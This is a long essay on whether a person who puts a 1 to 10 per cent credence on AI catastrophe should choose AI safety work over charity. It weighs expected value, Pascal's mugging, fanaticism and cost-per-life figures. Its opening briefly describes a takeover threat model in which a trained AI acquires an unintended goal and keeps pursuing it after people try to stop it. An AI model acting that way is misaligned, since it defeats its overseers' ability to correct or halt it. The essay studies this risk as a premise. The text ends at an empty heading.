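# Should someone who is only partly convinced of AI risk work on it? Decisions under moderate belief in a catastrophe

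## The choice and the quantities it depends on

People who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) think that humans may build systems more capable than themselves and fail to control them. Developers train a system by rewarding how it behaves on examples, and a system that behaves well on the examples may still have acquired a goal they didn't intend. If such a system is capable enough, it could keep pursuing that goal after people try to stop it. People could also lose control gradually, by handing over the running of the economy and the state to AI until they cannot take it back. Estimates of the chance that either path leads to a disaster on the scale of human extinction range from practically zero to one half or higher.

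*AI safety work* means technical research, policy work or funding meant to lower that chance. Someone who thinks the catastrophe likely needs little persuading to do it. The decision is harder for someone who thinks it possible but improbable, and who could use her one career and limited money for something with a surer benefit. If she puts the probability at 3 per cent, she expects that the catastrophe won't happen whatever she does, which is a reason to doubt that she should spend her career trying to prevent it. But that doesn't settle the question, since people routinely insure their houses against fires they consider much less likely.

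### What "not fully convinced" can mean

Someone who is only partly convinced of AI risk may doubt that a catastrophe will happen. A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim, and a credence of roughly 1 to 10 per cent in an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction counts as moderate. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a deliberately minimal argument for taking even the bottom of that range seriously. He holds that, given reasonable uncertainty, there is at least a 1 per cent chance that developers will build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within five years. He argues that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions because nobody can be confident that humanity would survive superintelligence for long.

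His 1 per cent is the probability that superintelligence arrives in those five years, so the probability of catastrophe is lower. Someone who thinks superintelligence would go badly half the time would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent over that period. His conclusion is also about what humanity as a whole should do. A society can spend part of its budget on a 1 per cent risk without any particular citizen having a reason to change jobs.

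Other people accept the probability, at least for the sake of argument, but doubt that anyone can do much about the risk. A commenter on Chappell's essay thought superintelligence in the next decade far less likely than 1 per cent, but added that safety work would be a poor choice even at 1 per cent, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist yet and because AI companies, universities and some governments already give the problem plenty of attention. The first objection weakens as real systems come closer to the imagined one, but the second is more durable, and its strength depends on how much one more person adds to a field that already has many. A reader who replied to Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, an essay on how effective altruists should present their case, made the general point that a problem's importance is not enough, and that one also needs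 some confidence in a plan for reducing it.

A person may also distrust her own estimate. She says 3 per cent but could as easily have said 0.3 or 10, and experience will not soon correct her. Another commenter on Chappell's essay observed that if the next decade passes without superintelligence, someone who gave it 2 per cent and someone who gave it 1 in 50,000 can both go on thinking they were right. David Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone assigns a claim a small but not negligible probability instead of arguing for it, then relies on the size of the stakes to make that probability matter. The objection seems fair when a number is given without support, but someone who says one in a million owes an argument just as much.

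Distrust of this sort does not by itself lower her credence. Suppose she thinks that learning more would lead her to a credence of 1 per cent with probability 0.9 and 21 per cent with probability 0.1. Her credence now is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 per cent, and weighing outcomes by probability gives the same result for her as for someone who is sure that 3 per cent is right. But she has much more to gain than that person from learning more before she commits herself.

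### Weighing outcomes by their probability

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A one in ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, even though it will save either 50 people or none. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, where the value of an outcome is its "utility", a measure of how much better it is than other outcomes.

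The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. To her, staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

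One argument for choosing in this way appeals to the long run, but it helps little here. By the laws of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times will very probably average close to its expected value per try, as casinos do. But people choose a career only a few times, as the same encyclopedia entry points out, and human extinction is not a series of independent trials.

A better argument does without repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, there is a scale of utility on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The conditions are these:

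- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If two gambles share a component, the shared part makes no difference to which of them she prefers.
- No outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability.

The last condition looks too strong to many people, who say they would accept no chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car. The condition about shared components has a well-known counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33 per cent chance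 of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in a 66 per cent chance of $2,400, which both options contain in the first choice and neither contains in the second, so the condition rules out holding both preferences. Many thoughtful people hold both anyway. Expected utility theory is thus a strong default that is still disputed in some cases, and a choice between a nearly certain good and a very small chance of an enormous one is close to those cases.

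The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the theory a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. In the umbrella example, suppose the chance of rain and the walker's ranking of the outcomes stay the same, but staying dry and encumbered is worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking free and dry 8. Taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

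In the same way, two people with a credence of 3 per cent can disagree about AI safety work without either being irrational. They may differ on whether eight billion deaths are eight billion times as bad as one, or on whether to count the future generations that extinction would prevent as well as the people now alive. Giving every life the same value and adding them up is a common and defensible moral assumption, but it does not follow from any theorem about preferences.

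### From the risk to one person's difference

*Baseline risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens if the person does nothing about it. It already takes in everything that other people will do. The *chance of making a difference* is the probability that the catastrophe would have happened without this person's work and does not happen with it. The two are connected by a simple product:

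**chance of making a difference = baseline risk × chance that the work averts the catastrophe, given that it would otherwise occur**

Doubting that the catastrophe will happen lowers the baseline risk in this formula, and doubting that safety work achieves anything lowers the chance of averting it. Because the formula multiplies these two quantities, the product can be tiny if either one is, even when the other is large. Someone who is sure of disaster may therefore have almost no reason to work on preventing it if they think the work is very unlikely to help.

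People argue about baseline risk much more often than they estimate the chance of averting the catastrophe. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* estimates each person's share of that chance by taking the probability that the whole research field averts a disaster that would otherwise happen and dividing it by the number of people in the field. If the field's probability is 10 per cent and it has, say, 10,000 people, each person's share is 1 in 100,000.

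A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, whereas someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person adds. A field of 500 people probably has well over half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 would have, so later arrivals add less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's total effort cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. That model is more sensible for a newcomer. But the 10 per cent for the field and the 5 to 10 per cent for a doubling are both guesses, and probably have to be, because there is no record of research fields averting extinctions from which to estimate them.

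A few people may do most of the useful work in the field, which would raise the average contribution above that of a typical researcher. A newcomer who has no idea how she will compare with others can reasonably use the average to estimate her own contribution. Once she has evidence that she will be a typical researcher, her estimate should fall below the average.

### A person with 3 per cent credence

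Suppose a woman at the start of a forty-year career has a 3 per cent credence in an AI catastrophe. The baseline risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if she stays out of the field, is also about 3 per cent, because one person's absence hardly changes it. If she stays in her present profession, she will give $20,000 a year to malaria prevention. If she moves into AI safety work, she will earn less and give nothing.

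The *opportunity cost* of the AI safety work is the good she would have done by putting the same time and money to their best alternative use, which in her case is the donations. These would total $800,000 over forty years. *Our Top Charities*, a list of recommendations from the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists costs of $4,000 and $5,500 per life saved for two malaria programmes. At an illustrative $4,500 a life, the donations would save about 178 people.

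Now count only the 8 billion people alive today, and count each life the same. AI safety work does as much expected good as the donations when

**chance of making a difference × 8 billion = 178**

and so when the chance of making a difference is about 1 in 45 million. There is only a 3 per cent chance that she will have a catastrophe to avert. Dividing by 0.03 gives the other form of the threshold: her work must have about a 1 in 1.35 million chance of averting the catastrophe, given that it would otherwise happen.

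The 1 in 45 million threshold depends on the number of lives at stake and how good her alternative is, not on what she believes about AI. Her credence affects only how effective the work has to be. At a credence of 1 per cent, she would need a 1 in 450,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that was otherwise coming, while at 10 per cent a 1 in 4.5 million chance would be enough.

The requirement therefore varies by a factor of ten across the whole range of moderate credence, but opinions about how much good the work does vary by more. The averaging method, with its share of 1 in 100,000, puts her at about thirteen times the threshold. If each doubling of the field's effort cuts the risk by 5 per cent, she breaks even when her career adds about one part in 100,000 to the total effort, which a newcomer to a field of a few thousand people would easily do. If each doubling cuts the risk by only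 0.05 per cent, she has to add about one part in 1,000, which most newcomers would not.

None of this settles what she should do, because the comparison rests on assumptions she might reject. Nine cases, some thought experiments and some real decisions, isolate these assumptions. She has given a 1 in 45 million chance its full proportional weight, though some people would say a chance that small should not count at all. She has taken for granted what it costs to save a life through malaria prevention. She has treated almost certainly saving 178 people as no better than almost certainly saving nobody, as long as the expected values match. She has also given no extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world.

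She has also relied on her own estimate of 3 per cent, although people who have studied the question longer disagree with her and with one another. She has assumed that she must choose one path for forty years, but she could split her money between causes, or try a safety job for a year and then reconsider. Her formula also has no term for harm. Safety research can give decision-makers false confidence or draw more people into building dangerous systems, so she has to subtract the chance that her work causes a catastrophe from the chance that it prevents one.

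## The stranger who asks for your wallet: when a chance is too small to act on

Suppose that God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven; if tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is 1 in a bajillion, a made-up, absurdly large number. He reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You answer that this looks like a *Pascal's mugging*, a case in which a huge promised payoff seems to justify a sacrifice even though the chance of getting it is tiny. He replies that it can't be one, because there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone will go to hell.

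The philosopher Elliott Thornley published this story in April 2026 as a comment on how people argue about AI. Some say that anyone who devotes herself to AI safety is falling for a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that she can't be, because the probability of catastrophe is high. The stranger makes the same reply, and it shouldn't persuade anyone to hand over a wallet. The baseline risk is one half, but the chance that handing over your wallet makes a difference is one half times 1 in a bajillion. With 10 bajillion people at risk, it would still save five people from hell in expectation, which is worth far more than a wallet. If you would keep your wallet anyway, the reason must be that handing it over is so unlikely to change anything, and it would be about as unlikely if the chance of hell were 99 per cent.

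*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, shows how natural the stranger's reply is. Its writer puts the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at perhaps 1 per cent, and points out that this is an ordinary probability, about the share of people who have red hair. A reader who works in AI safety replied that the risk may not be tiny, but the amount by which a typical person can change it is. The essay largely argues for regulation, though, and its reasoning is stronger there because a government can plausibly remove a good part of a 1 per cent risk. Thornley accepted this when a commenter raised it. If the risk is high, it is safe enough to assume that the world or the US government has a fair chance of averting it, but assuming the same of one person choosing a career requires an argument.

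Thornley thinks there is one. He says that the outcome is still open and that everyone is at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and company heads who will shape it, so you can influence them through a chain of other people. Another reader agreed that policymakers are fairly easy to meet, and said that many of them already distrust large technology companies.

A short chain of acquaintances shows that her influence could reach a president, but not how likely it is to change anything. To match the 178 lives that her malaria donations would save, the woman with 3 per cent credence needs a 1 in 1.35 million chance of averting a catastrophe that is otherwise coming. If her influence has to pass through four people, each link needs about a 1 in 34 chance of holding, since 34 to the fourth power is about 1.34 million. At 1 in 100 per link, a single attempt has a 1 in 100 million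 chance, which is far too small, although a thousand independent attempts over a career would raise it to about 1 in 100,000. Nearly everyone else is also a few steps from a president, including people who want the opposite policy, and she would have to subtract any chance of causing the catastrophe herself. Thornley's argument is enough to show that her chance is far better than 1 in a bajillion, but whether it reaches 1 in 1.35 million depends on guesses about the links.

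### How the charge reached AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Such numbers take only a few symbols to write. This is a problem for formal theories that give a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is, because the payoff can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried about a machine that simply followed the calculation, and he had no solution.

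In a comment, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should fall as the number of victims rises, because very few people can decide the fate of so many others. If he is right, this gives us a reason to refuse Yudkowsky's stranger, but it weakens the case for working on AI safety much less. Someone who starts with a 1 in 8 billion chance of being the person humanity's survival depends on can raise it a long way with ordinary evidence, such as a job at a leading AI company, but no evidence that a human brain could take in would do the same for a starting chance of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

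The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the problem as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal replies that the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then makes his offer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and in return he will get 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, for an expected gain of nearly 100 days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over. He could have objected that he gave his probability before he heard the offer, but this only helps if his doubts grow at least as fast as the promises.

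People kept making this charge against AI safety partly because of how its supporters had argued. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) cites a calculation of Bostrom's in which the future might hold 10^52 lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than any good anyone could do today. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub uses this sort of reasoning to ask for a pint, without claiming any magical powers.

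Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied in the mid-2010s that most people in the field did not rely on that kind of argument. One of them might believe, for example, that there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within a century, and a 30 per cent chance that harder and earlier work would solve the safety problem. They might also believe that a team of five who spend their careers on it would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points. The team's chance of making a difference is then 0.1 × 0.003, or 0.03 per cent, and each member's share is 0.006 per cent, about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin said that critics who thought these numbers far too optimistic should dispute the numbers themselves.

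The numbers are out of date because he assumed that five people would increase the world's effort by 20 per cent, which implies a field of 25. In a field of 10,000, one newcomer's proportional contribution is 400 times smaller, and her chance falls to about 1 in 6.7 million. If the credence in catastrophe is 3 per cent rather than his 10 per cent, her chance falls to about 1 in 22 million. That is still twice the break-even chance of 1 in 45 million, but it no longer looks much like the chance of an ordinary scientific breakthrough.

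### Risks of one in a million

Gregory Lewis's "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" gives examples of small chances that people already act on. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and fewer than one in a million flights has an engine failure that kills people. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, and passengers admire them for it. The chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that someone is watching for it. Lewis concludes that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging. A chance a thousand times smaller makes a project a thousand times less promising, but the project should still be compared with others rather than ruled out beforehand.

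The break-even chance of 1 in 45 million is well below Lewis's mark of one in a million. A much more hopeful estimate, which gives the woman the average share of 1 in 100,000 in the field's success, puts her chance of making a difference at 1 in 3.3 million. She would still need to be more than three times as effective to reach his mark. Lewis thinks 1 in 10 billion is reasonably called Pascalian, but he doesn't say where between one in a million and 1 in 10 billion that label starts to apply. Some of his own examples fall in that range, though. If fatal engine failures happen less than once in a million flights, the chance that one pilot's briefing prevents one must be smaller still.

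*Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025) objects to a similar comparison by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that a driver runs about a one in a million risk of death every 500 miles and nobody thinks her unreasonable for wearing a seat belt. The essay replies that a seat belt costs almost nothing, whereas money spent on reducing extinction risk could have gone to charities that help people now. That is true in absolute terms, but in proportion to what is at stake, the sacrifices are surprisingly close. The 178 lives that the woman gives up are 1 part in 45 million of the 8 billion she might save, and 1 part in 45 million of forty years of life is 28 seconds. A driver who takes a few seconds to buckle up for an 11-mile trip, on which her risk of death is about 1 in 45 million, makes a similar trade. So she can't reject the career just because 1 in 45 million is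 too small to think about, though she can still say that 178 deaths are a different kind of loss from 28 seconds.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Habits give no guidance once the chances get small enough, and philosophers have looked for a consistent policy that covers chances of every size. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this is hard. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and you accept again, since ten times as much life seems well worth a 0.1 per cent drop in the chance of getting it. If you keep trading, your ticket has about a 50 per cent chance of working after 693 trades and a 1 in 45 million chance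 after about 17,600. After 50,000 trades it promises 10^50,000 years with a chance of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. One response is to accept every trade. This leads to *fanaticism*, the view that for any sure good and any chance, however tiny, there is a prize large enough to make the chance of winning it better than the sure good. Another is to say that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The only other response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

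Timidity has implausible consequences, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 people the other 1 per cent. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change looks like an improvement, but a timid theory can imply that the final machine is no better than the original. If the theory is timid because it limits how good the world can be, the value of helping people here can also depend on how much good has already happened in distant galaxies.

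Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that even a tiny chance of a good outcome can be better than a certain modest benefit, if the outcome is good enough. In his main example, $2,000 will either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making endless blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

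Jacob Barrett replies, in *In Defence of Moderation*, that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong gets stronger the more one reflects, so the case against it doesn't rest on first impressions. Fanaticism also has formal problems. According to Beckstead and Thomas, it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and it ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite good.

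The woman choosing a career can leave much of this unresolved. Fanaticism is a claim about every chance, however small, and she faces only one, with 8 billion lives at stake. She could stop trading with the devil after 40,000 trades and still accept the odds reached after 17,600. The dispute matters far more to someone who counts 10^52 future lives, because even a 1 in 10^40 chance of saving them would outweigh saving 178 lives today.

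### Setting small probabilities to zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton answers the mugger by arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, and then choose by expected value. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested the same thing in 1714. One of Monton's reasons is that we live only once, and not for long, so someone who keeps taking extreme long shots will almost certainly die before one succeeds. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but weaker in ethics, because how the world goes depends on the gambles of countless people, some of which will succeed. Wilkinson's reply is weaker for extinction, since everyone who works on AI risk is betting on the same event.

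Monton's rule needs a threshold, and that choice alone can decide whether the woman's safety work counts. If the threshold is one in a million, her work counts for nothing, even on the hopeful estimate of 1 in 3.3 million, but if it is one in a billion, her work counts in full on that estimate.

The rule also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and someone who listed them separately would have to ignore them all. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, leads either to fanatical choices or to preferences that run in a circle. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends the rule with further repairs, such as shrinking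 probabilities gradually as they near the threshold and grouping similar outcomes before discarding any, but concedes that it has no answer to a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times the size of the one before.

Thornley's coin raises another difficulty, which bears directly on AI. If you keep your wallet, heaven and hell each have a probability of one half. If you hand it over, the probability of heaven rises by half of 1 in a bajillion. Neither outcome is improbable, so a rule that sets tiny probabilities to zero doesn't exclude either, and with so many people at stake you ought to hand it over. To refuse, you have to apply the rule to something narrower, the possibility that the stranger is honest and the coin would also have landed tails. An AI catastrophe with a probability of 3 per cent is not remote either. Someone who wants to dismiss safety work with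 a threshold has to apply it to her own chance of making a difference, and that is harder to defend than the common-sense idea that people may ignore wildly improbable events.

### Long shots in an uncertain world

Tarsney looks for a principle that separates ordinary risks from muggings without picking a threshold in advance. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Hardly anyone would choose a dominated option, but a principle that rules out only dominated options seems too weak to be much use. For example, neither a sure good of 1 nor an even chance of 4 dominates the other, because the first is more likely to reach 1 and the second is more likely to reach 4.

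The comparison changes once we add the value that the world will contain anyway, which everyone is very unsure about. Suppose this background value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The total then has a 41 per cent chance of reaching 60 with the sure good and a 42 per cent chance with the gamble. The gamble stays ahead at almost every other level too, and falls behind only at the very bottom, where the background range stops abruptly. If the background probabilities tail off slowly enough instead, there is no such edge, so the gamble dominates and even a cautious person has to prefer it.

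Long shots gain less from this. A gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success can't raise the chance of reaching any given level by more than 1 in 1,000, however large the prize, while the sure good of 1 raises it by about 1 in 100. A reasonable person may therefore decline the long shot. If the background ranged from 0 to 10,000 instead, the sure good would add only about 1 in 10,000, and the long shot could be the better choice.

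For a 1 in 45 million chance to compete with 178 lives in this way, the woman's uncertainty about the rest of the world has to span at least 178 × 45 million, or about 8 billion lives. Anyone who counts all people and animals, now and in the future, is more uncertain than that. Her chance is also well above one in a billion, which Tarsney has suggested as a rough practical limit below which people may ignore long shots. So if her work has clearly more expected value than the donations, his approach probably favours it, while leaving her free to walk away from the man in the alley. His approach doesn't give the same support to the work for someone who cares only about what she herself achieves, because uncertainty about the rest of the world is then irrelevant.

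### Ten thousand people with the same small chance

A commenter on Thornley's post defended AI safety without claiming that any one person has a large chance of making a difference. The commenter imagined a vast number of actions like handing over the wallet, which together guarantee heaven for everyone. Taking all of them is obviously worthwhile, but someone who refuses each one because its chance is negligible ends up refusing them all.

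The figures for AI are less extreme. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 3.3 million chance of making a difference, together they cut a 3 per cent risk to 2.7 per cent. In expectation, that saves 24 million people now alive. If they had donated instead, saving 178 lives per person, they would have saved about 1.8 million. Few people would call it a mugging if a government bought that reduction in risk at that price.

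The commenter granted that humanity's decision to put more people on the problem differs from one person's decision to join. Still, the total reduction is the sum of what each person adds as they join, so anyone who values the fall from 3 to 2.7 per cent can't treat every contribution as worthless. But the next person to join may well add less than the average, which is one ten-thousandth of the total.

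Seat belts seem to support adding up small chances. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that a driver who judged each mile separately could decide every time that the risk was too small to bother with, and so drive 500 miles without a belt, although she would have worn one for a 500-mile trip. A habit of wearing a belt reduces her lifetime chance of dying in a car, which is about 1 in 100. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that nearly everyone who considers a long series of decisions would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

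A reader of the seat-belt essay doubted that this carries over from one person's acts to many people's. If I talk myself out of wearing a seat belt today, I will probably use the same reasoning tomorrow, so today's choice affects my later risk. My choice of career has much less influence on what thousands of strangers do. The odds for a career also already cover many years of work. Even on the hopeful estimate, forty years of safety work have only a 1 in 3.3 million chance of making a difference, compared with a 1 in 100 risk from forty years of driving.

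Voting is a better comparison because the small contributions come from different people. Lewis cites a rule of thumb that the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the election is. With 10 million voters, that is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, which is close to the hopeful estimate for safety work. A vote can still be worth casting for the good it may do, because a larger electorate lowers the chance of deciding the election but raises the number of people who benefit from a better government. Wiblin argued that if elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, work on extinction risks isn't one either. But voting takes about an hour, and many people vote out of duty or to uphold democracy, so their voting is weak evidence that they would give up a career for the same odds.

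The chance of deciding an election also comes from a well-understood model, which the estimates for AI safety lack. A commenter on Lewis's essay proposed that a probability is Pascalian when someone has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis replied that it is better to lower a doubtful estimate, by a factor of a thousand if necessary, and then take the lowered figure at face value. The woman can do the same with her hopeful estimate of 1 in 3.3 million, which is about thirteen times the break-even chance. If she thinks it is too high by more than that factor, the malaria donations do more expected good, and she has an ordinary reason to stay in her profession.

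## The one per cent argument and the cost of saving a life

Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, thinks its supporters make their case more complicated than necessary. Newcomers often hear first about *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it. Nanda doesn't really consider himself a longtermist. In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* (2022), he says that he cares much more about people alive today than about people in the distant future, but that this hardly affects what he should do. He argues that if AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, that is reason enough to work on preventing it.

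Nanda thinks the 1 per cent figure is easy to defend. Evolution produced human intelligence under tight constraints, such as the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal, so engineers can probably build something more capable. Humans bear gorillas no malice, yet gorillas survive only because humans let them, and people could end up in the same position with AI. His own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, but he argues from 1 per cent because each extra claim risks losing the listener.

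People expect bridges and planes to be much safer than one failure in 1,000, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction is clearly a serious problem. But Nanda grants that someone could accept this and still reasonably think that global poverty or factory farming matters more. One reader replied that this concession undoes his conclusion, because longtermism may be needed to show that AI risk is the most important problem and not just a very important one. Nanda answered that people who disagree about priorities mostly disagree about facts, such as how likely extinction is, rather than about morality. Someone else objected that his pitch leaves out much of the reason for choosing this problem over others, and Nanda replied that a 1 per cent chance of extinction seemed sufficient to him when fewer than 500 people were working on it.

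When another reader asked how much difference anyone could make, Nanda offered some numbers that he admitted he had made up. He assumed a 1 in 1,000 risk, a 1 in a million chance that an additional person averts it, and 10 billion lives at stake, which gives ten lives saved per person. The woman with 3 per cent credence would save 178 by staying in her profession and donating to malaria prevention. If we keep Nanda's other numbers and raise the risk to 1 per cent, she would save 100 lives by working on AI safety, fewer than by donating. At 3 per cent she would save 300, and at Nanda's own 10 to 20 per cent she would save 1,000 to 2,000. On these numbers, the 1 per cent credence that Nanda says is enough is too low to support his argument, although his own credence is high enough.

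### A credence of 2.76 per cent

Liam Robins defends AI safety using a much lower estimate than Nanda's. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) explains how he estimated the probability that AI will doom humanity by 2040. He listed reasons why disaster might not happen and gave each a probability. For example, he gave 15 per cent to AI not matching humans by 2040, 30 per cent to greater intelligence bringing moral goodness, and 20 per cent to developers catching and stopping a dangerous system in time. This left him with a 30.63 per cent chance of doom.

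He then multiplied that figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because skilled forecasters thought the risk very low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments were behaving as if things would be fine. The result was 2.76 per cent. He says that several of his inputs are little more than feelings, but that a risk of this size is still worth reducing.

A reader noticed that the three multipliers cap the answer at 9 per cent, even for someone whose own analysis gives a 100 per cent probability of doom. The cap comes from mistakenly applying them to the probability instead of the odds. Robins calls the multipliers Bayes factors, which measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. A probability of 30.63 per cent is odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by all three factors gives odds of 0.04 to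 1, or a probability of 3.8 per cent.

Even 3.8 per cent is probably too low by his own reasoning. The forecasters presumably knew that earlier predictions of doom had failed and that developers weren't alarmed, so he counts some evidence more than once. A government official also told him to ignore what top officials think, because they know far less about emerging risks than he assumed. Dropping the 0.6 would raise the corrected figure to 6.2 per cent.

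He also values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion or more, about ten times the world's yearly output, so he would pay $1 trillion to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that would save 8 million people alive today, at $125,000 each. Many people would call that a good price for saving a life, but $125,000 could save nearly 28 people from malaria.

### The credence at which the costs are equal

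A reader of Nanda's essay made this comparison with lower costs. If $100 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it costs $12,500 to save each person now alive. Counting seven generations of 8 billion people lowers this to about $1,790. The reader thought this was roughly as good as malaria prevention but far less certain, and so a weak reason to change careers. Another reader thought $10 billion would be enough for the same cut, which lowers the cost per living person to $1,250.

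These estimates assume a cut of fixed size, which hides the effect of credence. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.05 per cent can't believe that any amount of money will reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. It makes more sense to ask what share of the risk the money removes. Suppose that $10 billion removes a hundredth of it. Then

**cost per living person saved = $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × credence × 8 billion) = $125 ÷ credence**

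At a credence of 10 per cent the cost is $1,250, and at 1 per cent it is $12,500. It equals the $4,500 cost of saving a life from malaria at a credence of about 2.8 per cent. Robins's figure of 2.76 per cent gives a cost of $4,530. Correcting one step in his arithmetic raises his figure to 3.8 per cent and lowers the cost to about $3,270, which is enough to put AI safety ahead.

The cost of the alternative varies too, though not by much. Besides its two malaria programmes, GiveWell recommends vitamin A supplements at $3,500 per life saved and cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination at $4,500. In 2026 it made its largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the grant should prevent about 67,000 deaths, which works out at roughly $4,100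 each. As the cost per life saved rises from $3,500 to $5,500, the break-even credence falls only from 3.6 to 2.3 per cent.

These comparisons are between donations, but the woman is choosing a career. Nanda told the reader that money is hard to turn into useful safety research, so someone able to do the research may do more good that way even if her donations would do more good in global health. But whoever pays her salary could have spent the money on other safety work. At 3 per cent credence, about $18,500 of average safety spending saves as many lives as the $20,000 she would donate each year. She therefore does more good in safety research if her work is worth over $18,500 a year more to the field than whatever else her employer would have spent her salary on.

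### How much of this is guesswork

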